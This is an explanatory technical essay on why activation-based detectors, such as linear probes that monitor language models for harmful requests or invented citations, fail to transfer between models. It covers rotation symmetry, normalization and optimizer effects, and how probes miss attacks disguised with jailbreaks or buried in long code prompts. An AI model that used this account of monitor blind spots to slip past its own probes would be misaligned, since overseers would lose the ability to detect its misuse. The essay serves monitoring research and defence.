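# Why detectors trained on one model's activations fail on another model

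## What an activation-based detector is and what transfer means

An activation-based detector is a small classifier that reads a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text. It flags the text when those numbers resemble the ones that accompanied, say, a harmful request, a lie or an invented citation in its training data. Several AI companies now use such detectors to monitor their models. Each detector is trained on one model's activations, but developers often replace their models, sometimes within months, so they would like to transfer a good detector to the new model. A common view is that this cannot work because two separately trained models have "entirely different" internal spaces. The steps in the argument for this view are all plausible, but some are better supported than others.

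### From text to activations

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of d numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives and adds the result to them. This running sum is called the residual stream, and d is the model's width. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) studies models with widths from 3,584 to 5,120. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a width of 4,096.

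An activation, written h, is the vector of d numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. All the vectors possible at that layer make up the model's activation space, and the d positions in the vector are its axes, or native coordinates. The trained weights determine what each coordinate holds, and nobody assigns it a meaning.

### How a probe works

The simplest detector is a linear probe. It consists of d weights, collected in a vector w, and one offset b, and it gives every activation a score:

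w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Finding good values for w and b takes labelled examples. Tsatsos used XSTest, a public set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share the same alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about killing a Python process, and its unsafe counterpart is about killing a person. For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the residual stream after one layer, averaged it over the last eight tokens, and put all coordinates on a common scale. He then fitted a logistic regression, a standard procedure that converts the score into a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts w and b until that number is close to 1 for the unsafe prompts and close to 0 for the safe ones. The language model does not change. The detector then computes the score for each new prompt and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

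A linear probe's score depends only on how far the activation vector h lies along the direction of the weight vector w. Moving h any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. The probe is therefore one direction in a space of several thousand dimensions, plus a cut-off.

### AUROC and the operating point

Suppose four harmful prompts score 4, 3, 1 and −1, and five harmless ones score 2, 0, −2, −3 and −4. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags three of the four harmful prompts, so its recall is 75%. It also flags one of the five harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 20%. These two rates describe the detector's operating point, which depends on the threshold.

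AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so chance level is 0.5. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85.

Subtracting 5 from every score leaves the ranking and the AUROC of 0.85 unchanged, but no score now exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so the detector flags nothing. Similarly, a detector applied to a new model can keep its ranking even though its threshold has become useless. Reversing the sign of every score lowers the AUROC to 0.15, but the scores carry as much information as before, and reversing the sign again recovers all of it. An AUROC around 0.5 suggests that the scores are uninformative.

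Even on the model it was trained on, a detector with a good AUROC can miss many cases at a given false-positive rate. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to flag invented names, dates and citations in the long answers of Llama-3.3-70B. The probe had an AUROC of 0.87, but at a false-positive rate of 10% it caught 65% of the inventions.

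### Why companies use them, and the Gemini case

Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. The obvious alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which can double the cost of the service if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe reuses activations that the monitored model already computes, and adds very little arithmetic. A second advantage is that activations reflect the model's state as well as the text, though how much this helps varies. Tsatsos's probes beat a classifier that saw only the prompt text by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC on XSTest, but by 0.03 to 0.20 on a second set of prompts.

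Companies often arrange detectors in a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute runs on everything and passes doubtful cases to later stages. Anthropic's production-grade system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe as its first stage. OpenAI added activation classifiers for cyber abuse to its safeguards with GPT-5.6. In a newer monitoring setup at OpenAI, such classifiers run at every sampled token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that need more compute.

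*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed probes that Google has since deployed. The researchers trained on only 3,175 examples, using activations from the model's middle layer. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. The probe they selected performed nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to do the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the inference cost, though the error bars on these comparisons are wide.

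In the same work, a plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 13.69% of short attack prompts, 70.48% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (rewordings or added strings meant to slip past safeguards), and 99.13% of attacks buried in very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging probably explains much of the long-prompt result, because a request of 100 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code contributes only one part in 9,000 to the final score. The selected probe, which averages only within short windows and keeps the highest result, missed 3.03% of the long-prompt attacks. Training on long prompts also helped, but at 22 times the training cost.

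The linear probe was not the only detector to fail on long prompts. A standard attention probe, a larger design that learns which tokens to weight most, missed 87.88% of the long-prompt attacks. This second result matters because the linear probe's figures may partly reflect poor training. On other datasets, the team's linear probes did worse than an ordinary logistic regression, which the team blamed on training settings tuned for larger probes. Detectors that worked on short prompts failed on long ones even though the model, and therefore its coordinates, stayed the same. A detector's failure in a new setting is therefore not by itself evidence that the coordinates changed.

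### Three experiments that share a name

Researchers use "transfer", "generalization" and even "cross-model" for quite different experiments, and success or failure in one is weak evidence about the others.

In the Gemini tests, only the data changed. The same is true of *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), where detectors of factual errors did not transfer even between question-answering tasks of similar structure. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports a milder case. Its probes performed nearly as well as a prompted 70-billion-parameter model, and they outperformed it once real examples from deployment were added to their synthetic training data. The remedy for this kind of failure is better or more varied training data.

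In a different experiment, the experimenter keeps the task but changes the model, applying a probe trained on a source model to a target model's activations. The probe is frozen, meaning w and b stay the same. If the two models' activations differ in width, the score cannot be computed, because a probe with 4,096 weights, for example, cannot be applied to an activation with 3,584 numbers. If the widths match, the score can be computed, but whether it still detects what the probe was trained to detect may depend on how the target was made. The target may be an unrelated model, trained from its own random starting weights, or a descendant, which a developer made from the source model's weights by fine-tuning, distillation training (fine-tuning on a stronger model's outputs) or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision).

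A probe can also be tested on text that another model wrote, with the probe's own model processing the text. Obeso and colleagues did this with five models, and each detector handled the other four models' answers nearly as well as its own model's, with AUROC typically within 0.02 to 0.04. These were not plain linear probes, since the team also trained small add-on weights inside the reading model. The activations always came from the detector's own model, so the coordinates never changed, and the result does not show that probes move freely between models, even though it appears under the heading "Cross-model generalization". *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) uses the same setup, with a linear probe on an "observer" model that checks text for claims its context does not support. This setup is useful, but running the second model takes extra compute, and the detector has no access to the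 internal state of the model that wrote the text.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a detector on Mistral-Small-24B using annotated answers from Llama-3.1-8B, and it did about as well as one trained on Mistral's own answers. Reusing labels this way saves expensive annotation, but it still requires fitting a new detector on the new model.

Real deployments can change several things at once, so *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tests a new dataset, a new model, and both together as separate conditions. Separating the effects is harder in work on factual errors. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines cross-model detection so that each model answers the questions itself. Moving the detector to a target model therefore changes both the activations and the answers, including the mistakes in them, so a low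 score has at least two possible causes.

### The argument against moving a probe

For the experiment that changes the model, the case for expecting failure runs as follows.

1. A linear probe reads one fixed direction in its source model's coordinates.
2. Training settles what a model computes but not its coordinates.
3. A second model therefore represents the same property along an unrelated direction.
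4. So the frozen probe's score there carries no information.

Bakker and Louizos write that developers build monitors for a single model "because their decision rules are expressed in that model's activation coordinates". They add that residual streams of equal width can use different bases (sets of axes). Deng and colleagues blame detectors' failure to transfer on "semantic inconsistency" between models' hidden states.

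A linear probe, by definition, reads one fixed direction. Larger probes read more than one, but their weights also multiply particular entries of the activation vector h, so they depend just as much on the source model's axes. To avoid this dependence, the detector needs a different input. Bakker and Louizos describe each text by its angles to a fixed list of reference texts, called anchors, so each entry in the description refers to the same anchor in every model.

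The claim that training does not fix the coordinates of a model's activations rests on the fact that, under some conditions, one can rotate the model's internal axes and adjust the weights to compensate without changing any output. Evidence that some part of the architecture or training algorithm favours particular axes would count against this claim. More direct evidence would be two models, trained from different random starting weights, whose activations matched coordinate by coordinate.

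The step to "an unrelated direction" does not strictly follow, because coordinates that are free to differ might still end up close. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically lie within about one degree of a right angle, so a measured angle well short of 90° between two models' directions for the same property would be evidence against this step. Tsatsos found rotations of only 17° to 35° between base models and their successors. But those successors start from the base model's own weights, so the finding limits the scope of the claim without refuting it for unrelated models.

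The claim that two models organise the same information differently is much stronger than the claim that they use different axes, and Bakker and Louizos have evidence against it. When they moved anchor-based probes between separately trained models, the probes kept on average at least 85% of their original AUROC above chance. At that rate, a probe that scored 0.90 on its original model would score at least 0.84 on the new one. The result varied with the task and the target model, and some transfers failed.

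We can test the conclusion by measuring the frozen probe's AUROC on the target model. Deng and colleagues measured 0.47 to 0.52 with raw hidden states, which is about what we would expect from the argument. One good result would not refute the conclusion, because a random direction usually separates two groups of prompts slightly, so the score for a single pair of models can be noticeably above or below 0.5 by luck. The scores would have to fall on the same side of 0.5 across many pairs, or clearly beat random directions on the same data. A score at chance also needs a check, because the target model may not represent the property at that layer. Tsatsos checks this by training a fresh probe on the target model with the same prompts and labels. If the fresh probe works and the frozen one does not, the target model represents the property at that layer, but the old direction misses it.

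## Why a model's coordinates are arbitrary

The argument against moving a probe from one model to another depends on the claim that training determines what a model computes but not the coordinates it uses. For transformers, a short algebraic proof shows that models can behave identically and still use different coordinates.

### Rotating a model without changing its outputs

Write the activation h as a row of d numbers. To rotate it, multiply it by a d × d matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I. Here Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A matrix with this property is orthogonal, and it preserves all lengths and angles. (Some orthogonal matrices are reflections, but "rotation" usually covers those as well.)

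The matrices in a transformer touch the residual stream in two ways. Some read from it: the query, key and value matrices of each attention layer, the first matrices of each feed-forward layer, and the final matrix that turns the last activation into logits, the scores of all possible next tokens. The others write to it: the embedding table, the output matrix of each attention layer and the last matrix of each feed-forward layer. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-Aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, set out a recipe that goes back to SliceGPT, a 2024 method for shrinking models. In row notation it runs:

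1. Multiply every token's embedding by Q. The first layer now receives hQ instead of h.
2. Replace every reading matrix A with QᵀA. The layer computes (hQ)(QᵀA) = hA, the same numbers as before. Nothing inside the layer changes, because the rotation has cancelled before the attention scores or the nonlinear function come in.
3. Replace every writing matrix B with BQ. Where the layer used to add zB to the stream, it now adds zBQ, and hQ + zBQ = (h + zB)Q. The stream that leaves the layer is the old stream, rotated.
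4. Do the same in every layer. The final reading matrix cancels Q one last time, and the logits are the old logits.

There is one more operation to check. Before a layer reads the stream, it normalizes it. Llama and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(h) = h / √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)/d)

The divisor depends only on the length of h, and a rotation preserves length. So RMSNorm(hQ) = RMSNorm(h)Q, and step 2 works as before.

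Engineers use this symmetry in practice. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) rotated Llama-2 models with a random orthogonal matrix before storing them at 4-bit precision, because rotated activations are easier to round. Given enough numerical precision, the rotation doesn't change the outputs, and the small losses the paper reports come from the rounding. A probe trained on the original Llama-2 would still produce a score on the rotated copy, but it would read the wrong direction even though both models give the same answers.

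### Learned gains and LayerNorm

In models, RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate i by a learned gain γᵢ after the division. This operation depends on the axes. Suppose the gains are 2 and 1. Applying them to the vector (1, 0) and then rotating by 90° gives (0, 2), while rotating first and then applying the gains gives (0, 1).

Absorbing the gains into the neighbouring weights before rotating solves this problem. Multiplying by the gains and then by a reading matrix A is the same as multiplying by diag(γ)A, which is A with each row scaled by its gain. With every gain then set to 1, the residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, and the new reading matrix is Qᵀdiag(γ)A. Absorbing the gains does not change the residual stream, so it does not change a probe's input either.

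LayerNorm, the older design in models such as GPT-2 and BERT, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. This average is proportional to the activation's component along the all-ones direction (1, 1, …, 1). A rotation generally changes that direction, so LayerNorm does not commute with it. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. Subtracting the average from an activation h is the same as multiplying h by the matrix M = I − (1/d)J, where J is the d × d matrix of ones. LayerNorm is therefore RMSNorm applied to hM, followed by the gains and an offset, and M, the gains and the offset can all be absorbed into adjacent matrices. Once M is part of the matrices that write to the stream, the model is an RMSNorm model and any rotation is possible. This removes the average from the stream, which is harmless because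 only LayerNorm read the stream and it discarded the average anyway.

Activations that a detector reads outside the residual stream have different symmetries. In a feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating the hidden units would change the result, but reordering them does not. In the gated feed-forward layers of Llama and Qwen, flipping a hidden unit's sign or rescaling it also preserves the result if the next matrix is changed to match. Rotating the residual stream does not change the hidden units.

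### What a rotation does to a probe

In an example model with only two coordinates, unsafe prompts have the mean activation (2, 0), safe prompts have (−2, 0), and the probe is w = (1, 0) with b = 0. The probe scores these means 2 and −2. Rotating the activations by 90° moves the means to (0, 2) and (0, −2). The same probe now scores both 0, so it cannot tell them apart, and AUROC is 0.5. Rotating the activations by 180° instead gives the unsafe mean a score of −2 and the safe mean a score of 2, so the ranking reverses.

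Smaller angles do less damage than one might expect. At an angle θ the means score 2cos θ and −2cos θ. If individual prompts scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, following a normal distribution, and the threshold stays at 0, the results are:

| Rotation | Scores of the two means | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 and −2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
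| 30° | 1.73 and −1.73 | 0.993 | 96% | 4% |
| 60° | 1 and −1 | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| 90° | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 180° | −2 and 2 | 0.002 | 2% | 98% |

At 60° the ranking is still good, but the detector raises seven times as many false alarms.

Rotating the model by any angle loses no information. On the model rotated by 90°, the probe (0, 1) gives exactly the same scores as (1, 0) gave on the original. In general, (wQ)·(hQ) = w·h, so anyone who knows Q can recover every score by rotating the probe along with the model. A frozen probe's scores can change because the activations rotate while w stays the same.

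A random rotation has a one in three chance of leaving the probe within 60° of the right direction in two dimensions, but almost no chance in thousands of dimensions. If u and v are random directions of length 1, and we choose the axes so that v = (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine of the angle between them is the first entry of u. The squares of u's d entries add up to 1 and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Each entry is also as likely to be negative as positive, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. At d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and roughly 95% of random pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031. An angle of 60° has a cosine of 0.5, which is 32 standard deviations from the mean.

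If the two groups of prompts keep the same distance apart and the same scatter in 4,096 dimensions, the probe's AUROC after a random rotation is typically within 0.02 of 0.5, which is chance. Real activations vary far more along some directions than others, so the AUROC on real models can be further from 0.5.

### Relabelings that keep the gains in place

A model's coordinates can be rotated freely only after the gains are absorbed into the other weights, but developers publish their models with the gains stored separately. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) examines which changes of coordinates remain possible if the gains must stay a list with one number per coordinate.

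An RMSNorm model can generally compute the same function in new axes only if the change is a signed permutation, which puts the coordinates in any order and flips the sign of any of them. After a change of axes Q, the gain matrix diag(γ) becomes Qᵀdiag(γ)Q, which must still be diagonal because RMSNorm has only one gain per coordinate. With gains of 2 and 1, a 90° rotation swaps the two coordinates and flips one sign, so the model only needs to swap the gains. A 45° rotation would give a matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal and 0.5 (or −0.5) off it, which RMSNorm can't represent. Two coordinates could be rotated into each other by any angle if their gains were equal in every normalization layer. Sweeney searched five public models and found many pairs with equal gains in a single layer, but none with equal gains in all layers.

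LayerNorm allows fewer changes of coordinates than RMSNorm because it subtracts the average. For the activation (3, 1), subtracting the average of 2 gives (1, −1). If flipping the sign of the second coordinate were harmless, (3, −1) would give (1, 1). But its average is 1, so it gives (2, −2). Flipping only some of the signs changes the average in a way that relabeling the coordinates can't undo. Flipping all of them does work, so a LayerNorm model allows any reordering plus one global change of sign. In a model of width 4,096, replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm allows 4,096 separate choices of sign instead of one. This matters in practice because standard tools for aligning two networks search only over reorderings.

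Wrong signs alone can make a probe fail. Suppose someone moves a probe's weight vector w to a relabeled model and puts its entries in the right order but ignores the signs, which are random. Sweeney shows that the cosine between this vector and the correct one has a mean of 0 and a variance of Σwⱼ⁴/(Σwⱼ²)². If all the weights are about the same size, the variance is about 1/d, as for two random directions in d dimensions. If nearly all the weight is on one coordinate, the cosine is close to 1 or −1, so the probe either works or gives reversed scores.

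#### Tests on relabeled copies

To check the algebra, Sweeney applied random relabelings to seven networks, among them Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-7B-chat, and compared the logits before and after on a few inputs. The largest difference was about 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping individual signs in GPT-2 changed the logits by up to 105.8, because its LayerNorm is not symmetric under those flips.

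Sweeney also relabeled steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. This test used vectors for sentiment, sycophancy and refusal in TinyLlama, a model of width 2,048. The relabeled vectors had the same effect as the originals to within 0.00003. But of the ten coordinates with the largest entries, the two versions shared on average between 0 and 0.05, no more than the 0.05 expected for two random sets of ten. A statement such as "coordinate 17 carries refusal", or a list of a probe's largest weights, therefore applies only to one stored copy of the model.

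The most striking result concerns LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that specialize a model for a task. Sweeney trained one to classify the sentiment of film reviews, moved it to a relabeled copy of the same model, and measured its accuracy there:

| Version of the adapter | Qwen2.5-1.5B | TinyLlama-1.1B |
|---|---|---|
| On the original model | 0.945 | 0.950 |
| Moved, with order and signs corrected | 0.944 | 0.950 |
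| Moved, with only the order corrected | 0.523 | 0.795 |
| Moved without any change | 0.622 | 0.770 |
| No adapter | 0.525 | 0.740 |

On Qwen, the adapter gave no benefit when the coordinates' order was corrected but their signs were not. Like an adapter, a probe multiplies particular coordinates of the activation, and Sweeney's rule for moving a linear probe is the same as the rule for moving an adapter.

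Sweeney treated the relabeling as unknown and recovered it by correlating the coordinates of the two copies. This method correctly matched every coordinate and sign on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A version that looked only for positive correlations matched about half the coordinates, because flipping a coordinate's sign makes its true match the most negatively correlated candidate.

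### Descendants and separate pretraining runs

In all these tests, the two models are copies that behave identically, unlike real pairs of models. Sweeney tested real pairs by matching each coordinate of one model with the coordinate of the other that behaves most like it on the same text, then counting how many matched coordinates had the same number in both models. The results depended almost entirely on the models' ancestry.

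Small base models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Llama-3.2 families matched their instruction-tuned versions in 100% of coordinates. Qwen2.5-1.5B matched its mathematical version, which went through much more additional training, in 96.2%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in 100% of coordinates and that parent's relatives in about 90%. It matched Qwen2-1.5B, which has the same width but comes from a separate pretraining run, in 0.2%.

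Fine-tuning starts from weights that already use certain coordinates, and in these cases nothing in the training favored exchanging them. Sweeney observed this in ordinary training and does not claim that an optimizer could never exchange coordinates. The values in those coordinates can still change. In the Qwen2.5 base and mathematical pair, the median correlation between matched coordinates was only 0.30. An adapter trained on the mathematical model and used unchanged on the base model raised its accuracy from 0.549 to 0.844, but one trained on the base model raised the mathematical model's accuracy only from 0.630 to 0.654. Matching coordinates are therefore necessary for transfer between related models, but they may not be enough.

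Sweeney compared models from separate pretraining runs, looking for pairs of coordinates that matched consistently on encyclopedia text, arithmetic problems and programming tasks. Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B had 28 such pairs out of 896, the 1.5B versions had 15 out of 1,536, and two TinyLlama runs had 10 out of 2,048. These few matches seem to be real, because when Sweeney pushed a coordinate in one of the 0.5B models and its negatively matched partner in the other, the changes in their logits had an average correlation of 0.185 with the sign flipped and −0.010 without the flip. But the correlation is weak, and a probe with weights on all 896 coordinates gains little from 28 shared ones.

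### Axes that training favours

In trained models, a few coordinates of the residual stream, called outlier dimensions, take values far larger than the rest. This contradicts the symmetry argument's prediction that no axis is special, because such outliers would be very unlikely if the axes were random directions. A basis whose axes stand out in this way is called a privileged basis.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally traced the effect to Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models. They ruled out layer normalization and the limited precision of computer arithmetic. A year later, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained a 12-million-parameter model on simple stories. The model developed outlier dimensions when trained with Adam, but the privileged basis did not appear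 when they used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves the weights directly along the gradient.

Adam behaves this way because it divides each weight's gradient by the recent size of that gradient. On the first step, this makes every weight with a nonzero gradient move by about the same amount. With a gradient of (3, 1), for example, Adam's first step points along (1, 1), at 45° to the first axis, although the gradient lies at 18°. If the axes are rotated so that the gradient lies along the first one, the gradient becomes (3.16, 0), and Adam steps exactly along it. Adam's step therefore depends on the choice of axes, whereas SGD takes the same step in both cases.

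*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) confirms this for transformers. Two models that differ only by a rotation have identical outputs, but they diverge from the first step of training with Adam. Outlier dimensions also appear to have no necessary function. The *S2D* paper (2026), which presents a method for making models easier to quantize, reviews experiments in which models trained with Adam reached an excess kurtosis above 100, while SGD kept it much lower. A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0, and high values indicate a few extreme coordinates. The rotations in *QuaRot* remove the outliers from trained models without changing the outputs.

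Newer optimizers may favour other axes. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that several of them, including Muon and SOAP, amount to rotating the gradient, applying a variant of Adam's rule and rotating back. But developers often still train the embeddings and the final matrix with Adam, and both connect directly to the residual stream, so Muon may not remove the preference entirely.

All of this shows that a model's axes differ from random directions. But a probe depends on whether two models use the same axis for the same thing, and Adam gives no reason to expect that. Flipping the sign of a coordinate flips Adam's step along it, and reordering the coordinates reorders the step in the same way. Sweeney derives this algebraically for the common variant AdamW, but without a training experiment. Adam thus favours axes over the directions between them, but it doesn't favour one axis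 over another or either direction along an axis.

Starting weights usually come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so any set of weights is as likely as the same set with its signs flipped. Every model a training run might produce therefore has an equally likely counterpart with the same outputs and the opposite sign on every residual coordinate. If a frozen probe from an unrelated model has an AUROC of 0.7 on one of the pair, it will have 0.3 on the other, so its average AUROC over all possible runs is exactly 0.5.

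Applying the same reasoning to reorderings and sign flips of individual coordinates shows that, in RMSNorm models, the cosine between the two models' probe directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, as it would for random directions. Outlier dimensions change only the shape of the distribution. If both probes put most of their weight on a few coordinates, the cosine is nearly always close to 0 and very occasionally large. The reasoning assumes that the two models share no starting weights and that nothing in the architecture ties fixed values to particular residual coordinates the way the original transformer's position codes did.

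### The limits of the symmetry argument

Because of this symmetry, a model's behaviour does not determine its coordinates. Sweeney argues that no procedure can work out which coordinate of one model corresponds to which coordinate of another from their inputs and outputs alone. Relabelling the second model's coordinates leaves its outputs unchanged, so the procedure would have to give the same answer as before, even though the correct answer has changed. Anyone who wants to match two models therefore has to look inside them or know their history.

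The symmetry relates a model to copies of itself that compute the same function. Two separately trained models compute different functions, so the symmetry does not prove that they differ only by a rotation. If they did, a probe trained on one and rotated to match the other would lose no accuracy. The actual loss has to be measured by experiment.

For small models trained on the same data, a good part of the difference seems to be in their coordinates. Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally gives a much worse network. But after Theus and colleagues aligned pairs of GPT-2 models, and pairs of image models, using rotations and other symmetries, the error rose little or not at all along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Sweeney trained two 10-million-parameter language models from different random starts. The largest rise in error along the line between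 them was 1.68 before alignment and 0.42 after signed relabeling.

Larger models from different pretraining runs look less alike. Sweeney fitted maps from Qwen2-1.5B's activations to those of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested them on new text. The best signed relabeling predicted the activations worse than guessing each coordinate's average. The best rotation explained 15% of the variance, while an unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch directions, explained 47%. Sweeney used one map for three layers at once, so a separate map for each layer might do better. Even so, the linear map explained three times as much as the best rotation, so these two models differ by more than a choice of axes.

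## How far independently trained models differ

Two models can arrange texts in the same way but along different axes. They can also differ in which texts they represent as similar, or one can represent a property that the other doesn't. "Entirely different" could mean any of these, and whether anyone can repair a detector that fails on a new model depends on which one applies.

### Three senses of "different"

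If two models differ only in their coordinates, one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, with the same distances and angles between them. Because a rotation is linear, a linear map can undo it completely.

The relative distances between activations can differ too. Suppose one model places a question about cooking at (0, 0), one about gardening at (1, 0) and one about poisons at (0, 2). The cooking question is then closest to the gardening question. If a second model places the gardening question at (3, 0) and the other two at the same points as before, the cooking question is closest to the poisons question. A rotation cannot convert the first arrangement into the second, because rotations preserve distances, but a linear map that stretches the first axis by a factor of 3 can.

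Linear maps also fail on some rearrangements. If a model puts unsafe prompts near two opposite corners of a square and safe prompts near the other two, no straight line separates them, so no linear map can produce a coordinate that does. A nonlinear classifier could still tell them apart. If the model instead gives safe and unsafe prompts the same activations at some layer, no map of any kind can distinguish them using that layer alone.

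A linear probe uses only one direction in activation space, so a linear map can transfer it between models with quite different geometries, provided that some direction in the target model tracks the probe's score on the source model.

### Changing only the random seed

The seed determines a model's starting weights and usually the order of its training examples. Models that differ only in seed have the same width, depth, tokenizer and data, so by construction only the values of their weights have to differ.

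Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, trained the same autoencoder on handwritten digits several times. An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. This one compressed each image to two numbers, so its activation space can be plotted on a page. Each run placed the digits differently, but the distances between them stayed approximately the same. The team found the same pattern in spaces with more dimensions. Their method assumes that retraining also preserves angles, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

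Few individual neurons match across language models trained from different seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds by correlating every pair of neurons across them over 100 million tokens. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. The models therefore differ by more than the order of their neurons, because the search would have matched neurons that had only been reordered. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that universal neurons appear early in training, that over 80% remain universal at later stages, and that removing them makes the model's predictions significantly worse.

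Two models can encode the same information even when their individual neurons don't match. If one model has 100 independent neurons of equal variance, and another stores 100 mixtures of them with weights of equal size but varying sign, each neuron correlates with each mixture at only 0.1 or −0.1, yet a linear map can recover all 100 neurons. According to the review in Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), early studies of networks trained from different seeds found something similar, with individual neurons rarely matching one to one but groups of neurons spanning shared subspaces.

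Researchers often replace neurons with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a list of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Figures for how many features recur "across seeds" often come from retraining the autoencoder with a new random seed on the same language model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), which studies autoencoders for Gemini, 91.8% of directions had a match after retraining when the list held 512 directions, 87.0% when it held 4,096, and 54.5% when it held 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3% for a list of 15, against roughly 30% in earlier work on large autoencoders. So about half of a long list can change even when the activations are the same. Anyone who compares two language models through such lists needs this figure as a baseline, because some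 of the differences may come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained from different seeds. The same large-scale structure appeared across the models, but details of its development varied. The paper compared susceptibilities, which describe how parts of a model respond to small changes in the data distribution, so it provides little direct evidence about activations.

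### Two measures that ignore the axes

To compare whole activation spaces, researchers run both models on the same n inputs. They stack the activations as the rows of two matrices X and Y, and subtract the average of each column. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. An equivalent recipe is to write down, for each model, the n × n table of dot products between inputs and take the cosine between the two tables. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and the models may have different widths.

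Mutual nearest-neighbour alignment asks only whether the models agree on which inputs are close:

mNN(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖˣ(i) ∩ Nₖʸ(i)| / k

Here Nₖˣ(i) is the set of k inputs closest to input i in the model that produced X, and Nₖʸ(i) is the same for Y. With k = 10, a score of 0.3 means that on average the models share three of each input's ten neighbours. The measure ignores how far away those neighbours are.

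Neither measure depends on the choice of axes. If Q is a rotation, (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, so the table of dot products and all the distances stay the same. A model and a randomly rotated copy of it therefore score exactly 1 on both measures, although a frozen probe moved from one to the other performs at about chance. This is the main reason a high score does not imply that a frozen probe transfers.

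A high CKA does not even guarantee that a fitted map would work. Suppose two models share one direction with a standard deviation of 10, and each has another direction with a standard deviation of 1 that is unrelated to anything in the other model. In a large sample, their CKA is 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999. A probe that uses the lower-variance direction would fail on the other model, and no map could fix it. CKA depends mostly on the directions that vary most, and a detector may use a direction that varies little. Nearest neighbours also depend mostly on the high-variance directions, because those contribute most to distances.

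A low CKA can mislead in the opposite way. If one model's activations vary equally along 100 directions, and another model has the same activations with one direction stretched tenfold, their CKA is only 0.20. Yet a linear map converts one set of activations into the other exactly, so any probe trained on one model would work on the other once the map is applied.

### Changing the architecture, tokenizer or training data

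If two models have different widths, their activations have different lengths, so a frozen probe trained on one cannot run on the other. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) gives the example of two image classifiers, one that stores "fluffy Persian cat" as 512 numbers and another that stores it as 2,048. A researcher can't compare the two lists entry by entry but can check whether both models place cats nearer to dogs than to vehicles.

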